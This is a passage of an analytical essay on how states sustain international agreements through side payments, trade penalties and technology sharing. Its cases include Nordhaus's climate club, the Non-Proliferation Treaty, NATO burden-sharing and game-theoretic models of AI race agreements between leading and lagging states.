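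Henke distinguishes deployment subsidies, which cover costs of the operation such as transport, equipment and soldiers' allowances, from political side deals. The latter are rewards unrelated to the operation's costs, for example debt relief or a trade agreement. Recipients may be willing but too poor to send troops, they may have something the coalition badly needs, or they may simply see a chance to bargain. In practice these motives overlap. Her sums include:

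| Operation | Recipient | Contribution | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War | Colombia | 1,068 ground troops | $500,000 a month, plus equipment |
| Vietnam War | Thailand | About 10,000 troops | About $50 million a year, plus equipment |
| Gulf War | Egypt | 33,600 troops | $7.1 billion of debt forgiven, plus help with other loans |
| Iraq, from 2003 | Poland | Command of a multinational division | Just under $1 billion over four years, partly for troops from other countries |
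| Afghanistan | Mostly Eastern European countries | Troops for the NATO-led force | About $9.4 billion in total, 2010–2015 |
| Darfur | Rwanda | About 3,430 troops | About $20 million in equipment and transport |
| Somalia | Uganda | Troops for the African Union force | $225 million from two American programmes, 2011–2016 |

States can recruit allies with threats as well as payments. According to ISSF, a review forum for security studies, the American secretary of state told Britain that relations would be in real jeopardy if it sent no ground troops to Korea. The Philippines, by contrast, received 48 million dollars.

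The payments often look cheap. In Vietnam, an American soldier cost the United States about 13,000 dollars a year, while its subsidies for each South Korean soldier were 5,000 to 7,800 dollars. But this comparison leaves out the political favours, which are difficult to price.

Partners can also demand more once the coalition depends on them. In September 1951, South Africa threatened to withdraw from Korea unless it could buy new jet aircraft. The United States sold it aircraft that normally cost 58,000 dollars for 5,447 each, and began to shield South Africa's apartheid government from criticism at the United Nations. Thailand's prime minister told his parliament that a small contingent would bring "various things in return". Half a century later, South Korea made sending troops to Iraq conditional on a change in American policy towards North Korea and, according to Henke, essentially got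 that change.

Henke attributes the high prices to scarcity and unequal information. A pivotal state needs more troops than others volunteer, especially in a controversial war. It also has to lobby other governments and seek approval from international organisations, which reveals how much it cares, while a potential partner can hide how little it would accept.

Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, show why hidden information can also prevent a deal. Suppose that a contingent is worth 100 million dollars to the coalition leader, and the partner's lowest acceptable price could be anything between zero and 100 million with equal probability. If the leader can make only one offer, its best choice is 50 million. The partner accepts half the time, and the leader gains 50 million when it does, or 25 million on average. An offer of 80 million would succeed 80 per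 cent of the time, but would leave the leader only 16 million on average. So the leader makes the lower offer and accepts a 50 per cent risk of getting no troops, even though a deal would have benefited both sides. (The numbers illustrate their general result.)

Turkey's role in the Iraq war of 2003 shows that a very large offer can fail for reasons other than its size. The United States wanted to send about 60,000 troops through Turkey and offered either a $4 billion grant or a cheap $34 billion loan, along with $2 billion in military aid and several trade concessions. The Turkish parliament voted against taking part. The two governments later agreed on a much smaller Turkish role, for which the United States offered $8.5 billion in loans.

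Even when a partner sends troops, the payer may not get the effort it wanted. According to the pessimists Henke describes, a government that joined for the money can keep its soldiers away from dangerous tasks, and the coalition leader cannot watch every unit or easily punish a partner it still needs. Optimists reply that soldiers compete for well-paid foreign postings and fear losing them. Henke does not measure which effect is larger.

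The recipient also worries that the payer may not keep its word. *Side Payments in World Politics* points out that side payments work only if they are credible, and raises the question of how states can make binding agreements at all. Poland reportedly lost interest in Iraq after its firms failed to win the reconstruction contracts they had expected and the United States refused to lift visa requirements for Poles.

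### Nordhaus's climate club

Penalties avoid some of these problems because the coalition does not have to find out the smallest payment each state would accept. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed relying on penalties in climate policy. In a lecture described by IIASA (2014), an Austrian research institute, he argued that the Kyoto Protocol failed because countries left once cutting emissions became expensive, and "there were no penalties for dropping out".

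In a climate club, every member sets a domestic carbon price at least as high as an agreed target and charges a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff is uniform, customs officers do not have to calculate how much carbon went into each product. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) found that without sanctions the only stable coalitions are those that cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties can hold a large coalition together.

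His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Each region compares the cost of the higher carbon price with the cost of the tariff. He tried target prices of 12.50, 25, 50 and 100 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. A tariff of a few per cent is enough to bring in nearly every region at a target price of 25 dollars, but at 100 dollars some regions stay out even with the highest tariff.

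The reason is that the cost of restraint rises faster than the carbon price, while the tariff penalty stays the same. If costs rise with the square of the effort, as in the two-stage game, doubling the carbon price quadruples the cost. Take a country that exports goods worth 100 billion dollars to the club and would lose about 3 billion from a 3 per cent tariff. If a carbon price of 25 dollars costs it 1 billion, it joins. At 50 dollars the cost is 4 billion and it stays out, and at 100 dollars the cost is 16 billion. (These numbers are invented too.)

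The 2015 model covers a single period. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021) extended the analysis to many periods and concluded that deep emissions cuts would require both strong penalties and rapid technological change.

Members of a club gain from charging outsiders a moderate tariff, because they collect revenue and foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep their customers. A complete ban on trade would hurt members as well, so outsiders might doubt that the club would impose it. Refusing to sell AI chips to states outside an agreement would be more like a ban, since the sellers would lose customers.

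Outsiders could retaliate with their own tariffs, but this would not help much against a club that covers most of the world economy, because an outsider would need the club's market more than the club needed the outsider's. The club first has to grow that large, however. If only the European Union belonged, the United States and China could retaliate on roughly equal terms. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law so that members could charge the tariff and outsiders could not lawfully retaliate.

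Trade law is a separate obstacle. Legal Planet's *Should the WTO Run International Climate Policy?* (2015) discussed his proposal as soon as it appeared. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate between one another and not to exceed agreed tariff rates, and a climate club's tariff would break both promises. WTO rules make an exception for measures to conserve natural resources, but it is harder to invoke for a tariff that also covers goods unrelated to emissions. Every WTO member, including the countries that would face the penalty, would have to accept any change to the non-discrimination rule.

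The Montreal Protocol's trade ban never led to a WTO dispute. It covered only ozone-depleting chemicals and some products containing them, and almost every country soon joined. The precedent is therefore more encouraging for a narrow penalty than for a tariff on all goods.

Powerful states do not always obey trade rulings. As Kennard and colleagues recount, the WTO ruled against American cotton subsidies in 2008 after a complaint by Brazil. The United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year instead of ending the subsidies. A climate club could likewise compensate a country that won a case against it, but this would weaken the club's penalty, and a poor member could hardly afford the payments.

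The club also burdens poor countries, which must either pay for a policy they cannot easily afford or lose export income. One response is to add payments and a grace period, as the Montreal Protocol did. Bertram, in *William Nordhaus's Climate Club Proposal*, is sceptical about the payments. Writing from New Zealand, he observes that calls for large transfers from rich countries to poor ones have been ignored for two decades, while small rich countries have used their size as an excuse to wait.

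No government has tried the full proposal. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched a Climate Club in 2022, but the club imposes no tariff on non-members. The evidence that Nordhaus's penalties work therefore comes from simulations, in which governments weigh costs and benefits accurately and voters do not demand retaliation.

### When payments and penalties worked

Payments alone have worked best when the payer wanted something visible for a limited time. For example, the leader of a military coalition can count the soldiers who arrive, even if it cannot tell how hard they will fight. The Southern African payments have lasted much longer, but geography and the loss of the South African market would hurt any member that left. Of the cases here, the Montreal Protocol, which combined payments with a penalty, is the best example of a permanent commitment to costly restraint.

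The effects of the fund and the trade ban are hard to separate. China and India joined after the parties had created the fund, which suggests that money mattered. But the trade ban was taking effect around the same time, and substitutes for CFCs were becoming available. Colombia's part in the Korean War is clearer evidence that payment can matter. Colombia had offered a frigate, and added ground troops only after the United States explained that it would cover their costs. However, Australia and New Zealand sent troops to Vietnam without asking for money, so payment is not always necessary.

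All three historical cases are coalitions that formed, which makes payments look more effective than they are. If a leader makes 20 offers and half succeed, but historians record all ten successes and only one refusal, the success rate will appear to be 91 per cent. Henke's study has some of this bias, since she selected operations that took place and examples that illustrated her argument well. She also warns that both sides prefer to keep payments secret. Her cases show that payments can bring a state into a coalition, but not how often an offer succeeds.

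The Montreal Protocol also addressed a problem that was unusually easy for its rich members to solve. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries agreed to cut emissions to 5 per cent below 1990 levels (*Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, Issues in Science and Technology). That treaty had no comparable trade penalty and achieved far less. But cutting carbon emissions cost much more than replacing CFCs, so comparing the two treaties cannot show how much difference a penalty would have made.

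## Keeping promises when the balance of power shifts

A state keeps paying a partner only while it needs something from that partner. The donors to the Multilateral Fund will need developing countries to do without CFCs for decades. But in a technology race, the need can disappear. If one state stops its research in return for yearly payments, it falls further behind each year, and at some point it can no longer catch up. The other state then has no reason to keep paying. Paying everything in advance moves the risk to the payer, because the recipient can take the money and resume its research. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both states would gain from a deal, but at least one will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can stop that state from doing so.

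A weaker state that foresees this will refuse the deal from the start. Suppose it begins one step behind, falls another step behind each year it stays out of the race, and would give up racing anyway at a gap of five. The stronger state promises to pay at the end of each year. In the year the gap grows from four to five, it will keep its money, because its rival can no longer race. The weaker state knows this, so it will resume research at a gap of four. The stronger state then gains nothing by paying at the end of the previous year, because its rival will resume research either way. It will withhold that payment too, so the weaker state will resume at a gap of three. The same reasoning applies at gaps of two and one, so the deal never begins.

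### Paying with technology

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examine whether technology could do what money cannot. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, which accumulate knowledge about AI. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states equally.
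3. Each discovery has a small chance of producing "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gets a benefit in every later period, and the loser bears a cost.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead can share some of its knowledge.

Knowledge also has value before the race ends. A unit that only one state holds earns that state α per period, while a unit that both hold earns each of them α/2. Suppose the leader has seven units and the laggard has five of those seven. The leader earns 4.5α and the laggard 2.5α. If the leader discovers an eighth unit and shares nothing, it earns 5.5α. If it instead shares one of the two older units that the laggard lacks, it earns 5α and the laggard 3α. Sharing therefore reduces the leader's earnings by α/2 in every later period.

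In the deal that Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit of knowledge each time it makes a discovery. The leader keeps only the final discovery, which produces transformative AI, to itself. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader gets a guaranteed victory, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also face half as many accidents on average, because only one state is testing new technology.

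Because the gap stays the same, this deal can hold where a cash deal cannot. The laggard could resume the race at any time with as good a chance as it had at the start, so the leader always has the same reason to share. Cash deals unravel when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off, since the laggard can then predict when the payments will end. If discoveries are rare, the payments last long enough for the laggard to accept them, and in some cases only cash works. Some proposals for sharing the benefits of AI offer access to a model without the knowledge to build one. Such access resembles cash because the gap can still grow.

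The drawback of sharing technology is that the laggard stays dangerous. Stafford and Trager concede that cash would be more likely to preserve the agreement if an unexpected event gave the laggard a new reason to race. Their deal also relies on the threat of a permanent race after a single breach. Barrett's doubt about such threats applies here too, because both states might do better to forgive the breach and start again.

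### How far behind the laggard should be

In the model, a laggard with almost no chance of winning is the easiest partner if knowledge is worth little before the race ends. It then gives up by itself, or accepts technology from a leader that wants to avoid accidents. But if knowledge is valuable enough, even this laggard does research for the sake of smaller discoveries, and the leader may see no reason to offer it anything to stop.

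In one of the paper's examples, each unit of knowledge earns 0.9 per period, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time and one discovery in ten ends the race. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. The deal works only when the leader is two units ahead. If the gap is one unit, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway and can keep its discoveries to itself.

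If the harm from losing is only 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard leads to a deal. The laggard would always accept one, but the leader would never offer it. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, because they make the leader more afraid of losing.

These results come partly from proofs and partly from computation with chosen numbers. They show that such deals can exist, but give little indication of how often real states could reach them. Finke's seven-month American lead, for example, cannot be converted into a number of units. Stafford and Trager also leave out war and sabotage. In a model by Bas and Coe, a state without a deal watches its rival's nuclear programme and attacks when success seems near. A leader that could do this would have less need to share, but the laggard would have more reason to accept a poor offer.

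### Secret research and shrinking warning times

Stafford and Trager's basic model assumes that each state can see what the other does, but two variants drop this assumption. In one, the laggard can do research secretly while still receiving technology, but an accident would reveal the research. The laggard sometimes gains by cheating in this way, and the leader then refuses to share. It does not gain if transformative AI is many discoveries away, or if accidents are likely or severe.

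In the other variant, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one unit on fixed dates. A leader that has gone a long time without a discovery may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether it is cheating. The deal can therefore collapse even though neither state broke it, but for some parameter values both states still accept it. In each variant, only one state can hide something from the other. Governments negotiating over AI could probably both do so, and the paper does not test that case.

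*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an agreement on superintelligence could work even if verification were far from perfect. It treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, holding back alone is worth −10, and racing is worth 0. The state will hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will too. If racing is so dangerous that it is worth −5, the state needs to be only more than 25 per cent sure. But a government that expects to win the race and control the result may prefer winning to mutual restraint, in which case it will cheat even if it fully trusts the other state.

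The balance of power can shift even when both sides comply fully. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centres, so that their compute doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it relies heavily on the leader's discoveries. Two years into the pause, the extra compute would cut this to 5.7 months. As the pause continues, the leader therefore has less time to notice a secret programme and respond.

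As the warning time shrinks, deterring cheats takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the outset. The payoffs behind these figures are assumptions, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism still seems sound, and it suggests that a pause should also limit new data centres, because growth in compute shortens the warning time.

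### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as their historical test. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected that they would be giving up nuclear weapons without compensation, and American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building one within a decade. The United Nations General Assembly approved the draft only after the superpowers had added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. In return, the non-nuclear members accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

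Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits their model's case of a middle-sized gap. In their view, some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to prefer help with reactors. The fit is loose, because nobody in the model has won the prize yet, whereas five states already had nuclear weapons in 1968. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a trade, because the United States did not feel bound to help its members and was helping some non-members. Yet he reports that non-nuclear states refused to join unless they received something in exchange, which supports Stafford and Trager's account of what those states wanted.

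In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most major nuclear suppliers then began to insist that recipients join non-proliferation agreements as a condition of help.

India's test also illustrates the main danger of using technology as a side payment. Stafford and Trager cite Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), among other studies, as evidence that civilian nuclear aid makes states more likely to seek weapons. Part of this link may exist because governments that want a bomb also ask for reactors. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, which suggests that the capability can spread much further than the weapons.

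### Separate deals and exclusion

Civilian technology was not enough for some states. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) explains why the superpowers combined one treaty with many private deals. A single offer to every state takes less negotiation, but it has to satisfy the most reluctant state and so gives the others more than they require. Separate offers can match what each state requires, but they take more negotiation because each deal has to be worked out individually.

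In an invented example, giving up the bomb costs seven states 1 each, two states 4 each and one state 20, and each separate deal costs 2 to negotiate. A uniform offer that satisfies all ten must be 20 each, for a total of 200. Ten separate deals cost 55. A treaty that offers everyone 1, with additional deals to raise the offer to 4 for the two states that need it, brings in nine states for 19. Adding the last state would cost another 22, so the founders do better to leave it out if its membership is worth less than that.

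Verdier's cases follow this pattern:

| Cost of giving up the bomb | What the superpowers did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offered the treaty's terms alone | Sweden, Mexico, Peru, Senegal |
| Medium | Added protection, money or threats | NATO allies, Japan, South Korea, Egypt, Ukraine |
| High | Made no deal and restricted nuclear trade | India, Pakistan, Israel |

When South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could produce plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction. It also promised to keep its troops in South Korea.

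The penalties for staying out were less consistent than Verdier's model suggests. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) reports that after Israel, South Africa and Pakistan had gone ahead with nuclear weapons, American officials tried to persuade them to hide the weapons and not to test them. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade restrictions, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

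Either superpower could have undermined the nuclear nonproliferation regime by helping its clients build bombs. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to prevent this. Each had seen nuclear allies disrupt its alliance, and by working together they shared the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. They were able to coerce a few states only because most complied voluntarily. The states that complied did so partly because they expected the superpowers to stop their rivals from building bombs too.

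The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, thinks this account neglects the wider Cold War. He puts more weight on Soviet fear of a West German bomb and on the nuclear parity that pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. His objection is about why they cooperated, and it does little to weaken the claim that they did.

Expectations can also undo the arrangement. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warns in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that if more countries pursue nuclear weapons, a good number of others will follow.

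The NPT's weakest promise is the nuclear powers' commitment to negotiate disarmament, which the non-nuclear states had no means of enforcing. Verdier writes that the United States and the Soviet Union never delivered. That is somewhat harsh, since a 1991 treaty limited each to about 6,000 deployed strategic warheads, but neither came close to disarming. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, so its members could have threatened not to renew it. They gave up that threat in 1995 when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

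Ukraine gave up more when it agreed in 1994 to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for money, reactor fuel and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so they may have been worth less to it than their number suggests. But it could not take them back when Russia broke its promise.

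### When a donor leaves

The Just Energy Transition Partnerships show that a payer can also leave because its government changes, a possibility the models do not include. In these partnerships, groups of rich countries promised money to coal-dependent countries that agreed to move to cleaner energy. They pledged $8.5 billion to South Africa in 2021. In 2022, public and private lenders pledged $20 billion to Indonesia and $15.5 billion to Vietnam.

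Most of the money was loans and guarantees, and grants made up only about 4 per cent of South Africa's original package. The money also came slowly. France and Germany each lent South Africa €300 million in 2022, but early in 2025 Indonesia's climate envoy complained that his country had not received a single dollar. He was exaggerating, since donors had paid for studies and some smaller projects, but the large investments had barely begun.

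In March 2025, the Trump administration withdrew from all three partnerships. South Africa lost $56 million in promised grants and a possible $1 billion of commercial investment, which reduced its total pledges from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion. Some projects that relied on American grants ended. The other donors stayed, and Germany replaced the United States as joint leader of the Indonesian partnership.

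The damage was limited because the United States had been one of several payers and had paid little. The recipients had also kept some freedom to change course. South Africa closed one old coal plant in 2022, but in 2024, before the American withdrawal, its state power company postponed the closure of three others until 2030. Power shortages gave it a strong reason to do so whatever the donors paid. A country that had closed all its coal plants in advance would have been much worse off when the money stopped.

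### Hidden outside options

*How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) shows that states could still fail to agree even if these problems were solved, so that payments cost nothing to make and somebody enforced every agreement. This is because cooperation changes how each state would fare if cooperation ended. For example, a country that closes factories to specialise for a partner's market then has more to lose from a breakdown, and its partner can use this to demand better terms.

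In his model, two states can choose deep cooperation, which is hard to reverse, or shallow cooperation, which is easier to reverse but worth less. Suppose that deep cooperation is worth 4 in total and shallow cooperation 1. Once deep cooperation is under way, a breakdown would cost a robust state 1 and a vulnerable state 7. The two then renegotiate, and each gets its breakdown payoff plus half of what they save by continuing. They save 4 + 1 + 7 = 12, so the robust state gets −1 + 6 = 5 and the vulnerable one −7 + 6 = −1. (The model is Urpelainen's, but these numbers are only an illustration.)

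The vulnerable state will refuse unless the robust one compensates it. A payment of 2 would leave the vulnerable state with 1 and the robust one with 3, more than the 0.5 each would get from shallow cooperation. But only the state itself knows whether it is vulnerable. A robust state gains 2 by pretending to be vulnerable, because it either avoids paying a vulnerable partner or receives payment from a robust partner that admits to being robust. Every state therefore claims to be vulnerable, and the compensation scheme fails.

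Unequal states then often settle for shallow cooperation. The vulnerable state may even have to pay the robust one, because the robust state would otherwise have no reason to admit its strength. Urpelainen compares this with the 1988 trade agreement between the United States and Canada, in which Canada made most of the concessions although it had more to fear from a breakdown.

He also cites a joint European fighter aircraft project that failed in the 1980s. France worried that West Germany would use the shared technology to build competing aircraft by itself, and refused an equal partnership without a substantial payment. An AI leader could have the same fear if it shared technology with a state and could not judge whether that state could continue alone.

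A state could prove that it is vulnerable by doing something too burdensome for a robust state to imitate. Urpelainen doubts that many such signals exist, because robust states usually find any adjustment easier. Handing decisions to an international organisation would make renegotiation harder, but powerful members can still influence the organisation informally, and governments have to carry out its decisions at home.

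### Instalments, escrow and notice

Negotiators can reduce the gain from breaking a deal even if they cannot remove it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement needs less trust when a state gains less by moving first.

Instalments apply this idea to money. If a payer owes 100 for ten years of restraint in a single sum, due at the start or the end, one side can cheat the other of the full amount. With ten yearly payments, neither can cheat the other of more than 10 at a time. But no payment follows the last instalment, so a deal with a known end can still break down. The Multilateral Fund reduces this problem by renewing its payments every three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of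 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes introducing its rules in stages.

Instalments do little to hold a deal together without trust, as the 1994 agreement with North Korea shows. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for a promise of two power reactors, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and, with its partners, stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then restarted its plutonium programme. The instalments had limited each side's losses, but both sides had found reasons to doubt that the other would deliver the rest.

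With escrow, the payer deposits the money with a third party, which releases it once the recipient has done its part. In January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money after Iran freed 52 American hostages. This worked because the exchange took a day and anyone could verify it. In 2023, $6 billion of Iranian money went to restricted accounts in Qatar as part of another prisoner exchange. Within weeks, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to deny Iran access to it. If the recipient has to restrain itself for years, the third party must be able to resist pressure from the payer for that whole time.

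A notice period gives the remaining members time to prepare for an exit. The NPT requires three months. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. In Gan's example, three months' notice would be a useful addition to the 5.7 months that the leader has after two years, but only against a follower that announces its exit and does no forbidden research in the meantime.

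The other members can also give a member more to lose by leaving. In 2009 the United Nations Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to demand their material and equipment back from a state that ends its inspection agreement. An AI agreement could attach the same condition to chips, although a state that left would keep whatever knowledge it had received and any models it had already copied.

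## What the dominant member provides and what it demands

Some member has to supply the money, reactors or chips that hold a coalition together, and in most of the cases so far it was the United States. Hegemonic stability theory holds that international cooperation needs a dominant state in this role. The theory builds on the economist Charles Kindleberger's 1973 history of the Great Depression, which argued that the slump lasted so long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. A stabiliser would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lent abroad when private lenders withdrew, and supplied cash to banks in a panic.

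Keohane (1982) argues in *The Demand for International Regimes* that an actor that is large relative to the group has more to gain both from providing a collective good and from organising others to provide it. In the simplest case, it acts alone, like the state that gains 5 and loses 4 from its restraint. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

The historical evidence is thin, with only three periods to compare. Trade was fairly open when Britain led in the late nineteenth century and when the United States led after 1945, and it collapsed in between. Keohane notes that historians were already questioning whether Britain had been dominant. He later argued that rules created under a dominant state can outlast its dominance, because keeping them is easier than negotiating new ones.

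According to Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), critics of hegemonic stability theory attacked three of its assumptions: that a dominant state wants free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that only a privileged group can supply it. A large country can sometimes gain more from a tariff than from free trade, as the members of a climate club can. It can also close its market to one country while leaving it open to others, whereas no country can be excluded from a true public good such as a stable climate.

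In 1985, the political scientist Duncan Snidal made the best-known case against the need for a single leader. He argued that providing the good requires only a group of states that gains enough to do so even if everyone else free-rides. A dominant state can be such a group by itself, but if it declines, two or three large states may take its place. Each knows that the others cannot provide the good without it, so none can safely free-ride. The decline of a dominant state can therefore lead to more cooperation and a fairer division of the burden.

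The two-stage game, in which states decide whether to join and then choose their effort, shows how this can happen (the calculation is not Snidal's). If three states have stakes of 7, 1 and 1, no agreement among them is stable without side payments, and they provide 9 units of effort in total. If their stakes are 3, 3 and 3, all three can form a self-enforcing agreement and provide 27 units. The state with a stake of 7 could also get 27 units by paying the other two 30 each, and it would still be better off than if it left. Four equal states could not hold an agreement together. So a few large states can replace a dominant one if there are very few of them.

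*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes the G7 as a joint stabiliser of this kind. The G7 has more members than the simple game allows, but regular meetings of ministers and central bankers may make it easier to notice and respond to free riding.

### Who pays for an alliance

A dominant member that provides a public good may end up paying for nearly all of it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, show why with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence on its own and Little Atlantis 3. If both kept this up as allies, each would enjoy 13 units, more than either would pay for. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is 10. Little Atlantis already has more than the 3 units it wanted, so it buys nothing. (The quantities are invented.)

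This result is too extreme, because free protection leaves Little Atlantis with spare money, and it may spend some of that on defence. But Big Atlantis still supplies more than its proportional share. If it is twice as large and supplies twice as much, an extra unit of defence is worth twice as much to it as to Little Atlantis but costs both the same, so Big Atlantis adds more or Little Atlantis cuts back. The alliance also buys too little defence overall, because each ally ignores what its spending is worth to the other.

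The large ally has trouble bargaining for a smaller share of the costs. It could threaten to disarm, but it would suffer most from doing so. It could threaten to leave a small ally undefended, but it has usually promised in the treaty to defend that ally, before anyone agreed on how to share the costs. Zeckhauser, looking back on the article, sees the same pattern in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, where Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep production cuts to keep the price up.

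Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 14 NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9 per cent of its output on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across the 14, the rank correlation between a country's output and the share it spent on defence was 0.49 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is statistically significant but depends on a few countries. Portugal, one of the smallest members, spent 7.7 per cent, partly because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Portugal. It falls to 0.36 without the United States, which could easily be chance.

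Better evidence comes from NATO's shared pipelines and depots. Here the allies agreed in advance what percentage of every project each would pay. A small country that voted for another pipeline then paid only a fraction of its cost, so it had less reason to hold back. The shares below follow from Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960:

| Member | Share of the allies' income | Share of their military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
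|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| West Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Belgium | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The cost-sharing method is probably not the only cause of this reversal. As Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge, the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually came to belong to the host countries, which also earned money from building them.

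The theory in its simple form fits later data less well, because the link between size and defence spending weakened from the late 1960s. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler attributed this to NATO's move away from relying on nuclear retaliation. An American nuclear threat protects every ally, while a tank division in Bavaria mostly protects that region, so the allies had more reason to buy their own conventional forces. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found signs of the old pattern again in the 2000s.

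By NATO's estimates for 2025, Poland spent about 4.5 per cent of its output on defence, Lithuania 4.0, Latvia 3.7 and the United States 3.2. Spain, whose economy is far larger than Lithuania's, spent 2.0. These figures contradict the idea that large countries always spend proportionately more, but not the model behind it, since Olson and Zeckhauser expected a country on the enemy's border to value defence more than one farther away. Size was a convenient measure of a country's stake in defence, but since Russia invaded Ukraine, distance from Russia has been a better one.

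They also predicted that American appeals for "fair" shares would achieve little and cause resentment. Only three allies spent 2 per cent of their output on defence in 2014, but every ally was expected to in 2025. Fear of Russia explains part of the increase, and American threats to stop protecting allies that paid too little may explain some of it. If so, the threat to leave a small ally undefended is more credible than the model assumes.

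### When joining leaves a state worse off

So far the dominant member looks like a generous victim. Snidal distinguished this benevolent picture from a coercive one, in which the leader makes the others pay. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes a way to do so without threatening anyone. Suppose that three states trade without an agreement and the weakest earns 5. The other two then sign a trade deal, and the weakest loses customers to them. It now earns 2 outside the deal and would earn 3 inside, so it asks to join. Nobody has forced it, and joining does make it better off by 1. But it is 2 worse off than if the deal had never existed. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

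Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power". His main example is Mexico, whose governments had long rejected free trade with the United States. After the United States and Canada signed their agreement in 1988, Mexican exporters faced worse terms than their Canadian competitors, and in 1990 Mexico asked for its own deal. President Carlos Salinas also wanted to attract investors and make his reforms hard to reverse, so the Canadian deal was probably not his only reason. Still, voluntary membership does not prove that the coalition has made a state better off.

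This kind of power depends on a benefit that members can deny to outsiders. Cutting emissions does not create such a benefit by itself, but the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did.

Weaker states often cannot defend themselves by acting together. The working paper *Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities and International Trade Agreements* (Limao and Saggi, 2011) explains why. Its model has one large country that trades with many small ones, which together have as much market power as it does. If the large country breaks an agreement by raising its tariffs, the small ones would gain from jointly raising theirs, because this would push down the price they pay for its exports. But a single small country's tariff hardly affects that price, and most of the benefit goes to the other importers, while the country's own consumers pay more. Each small country therefore leaves the punishment to the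 rest, and the large country can predict this.

Small countries' buying power can be dispersed. In 2009 South and Central America together bought 10 per cent of American exports, but every country there except Brazil bought less than 1 per cent. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a WTO case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. But it could hardly retaliate without hurting itself more than the United States. Brazil did not have this problem, and it won yearly payments from the United States in its cotton dispute.

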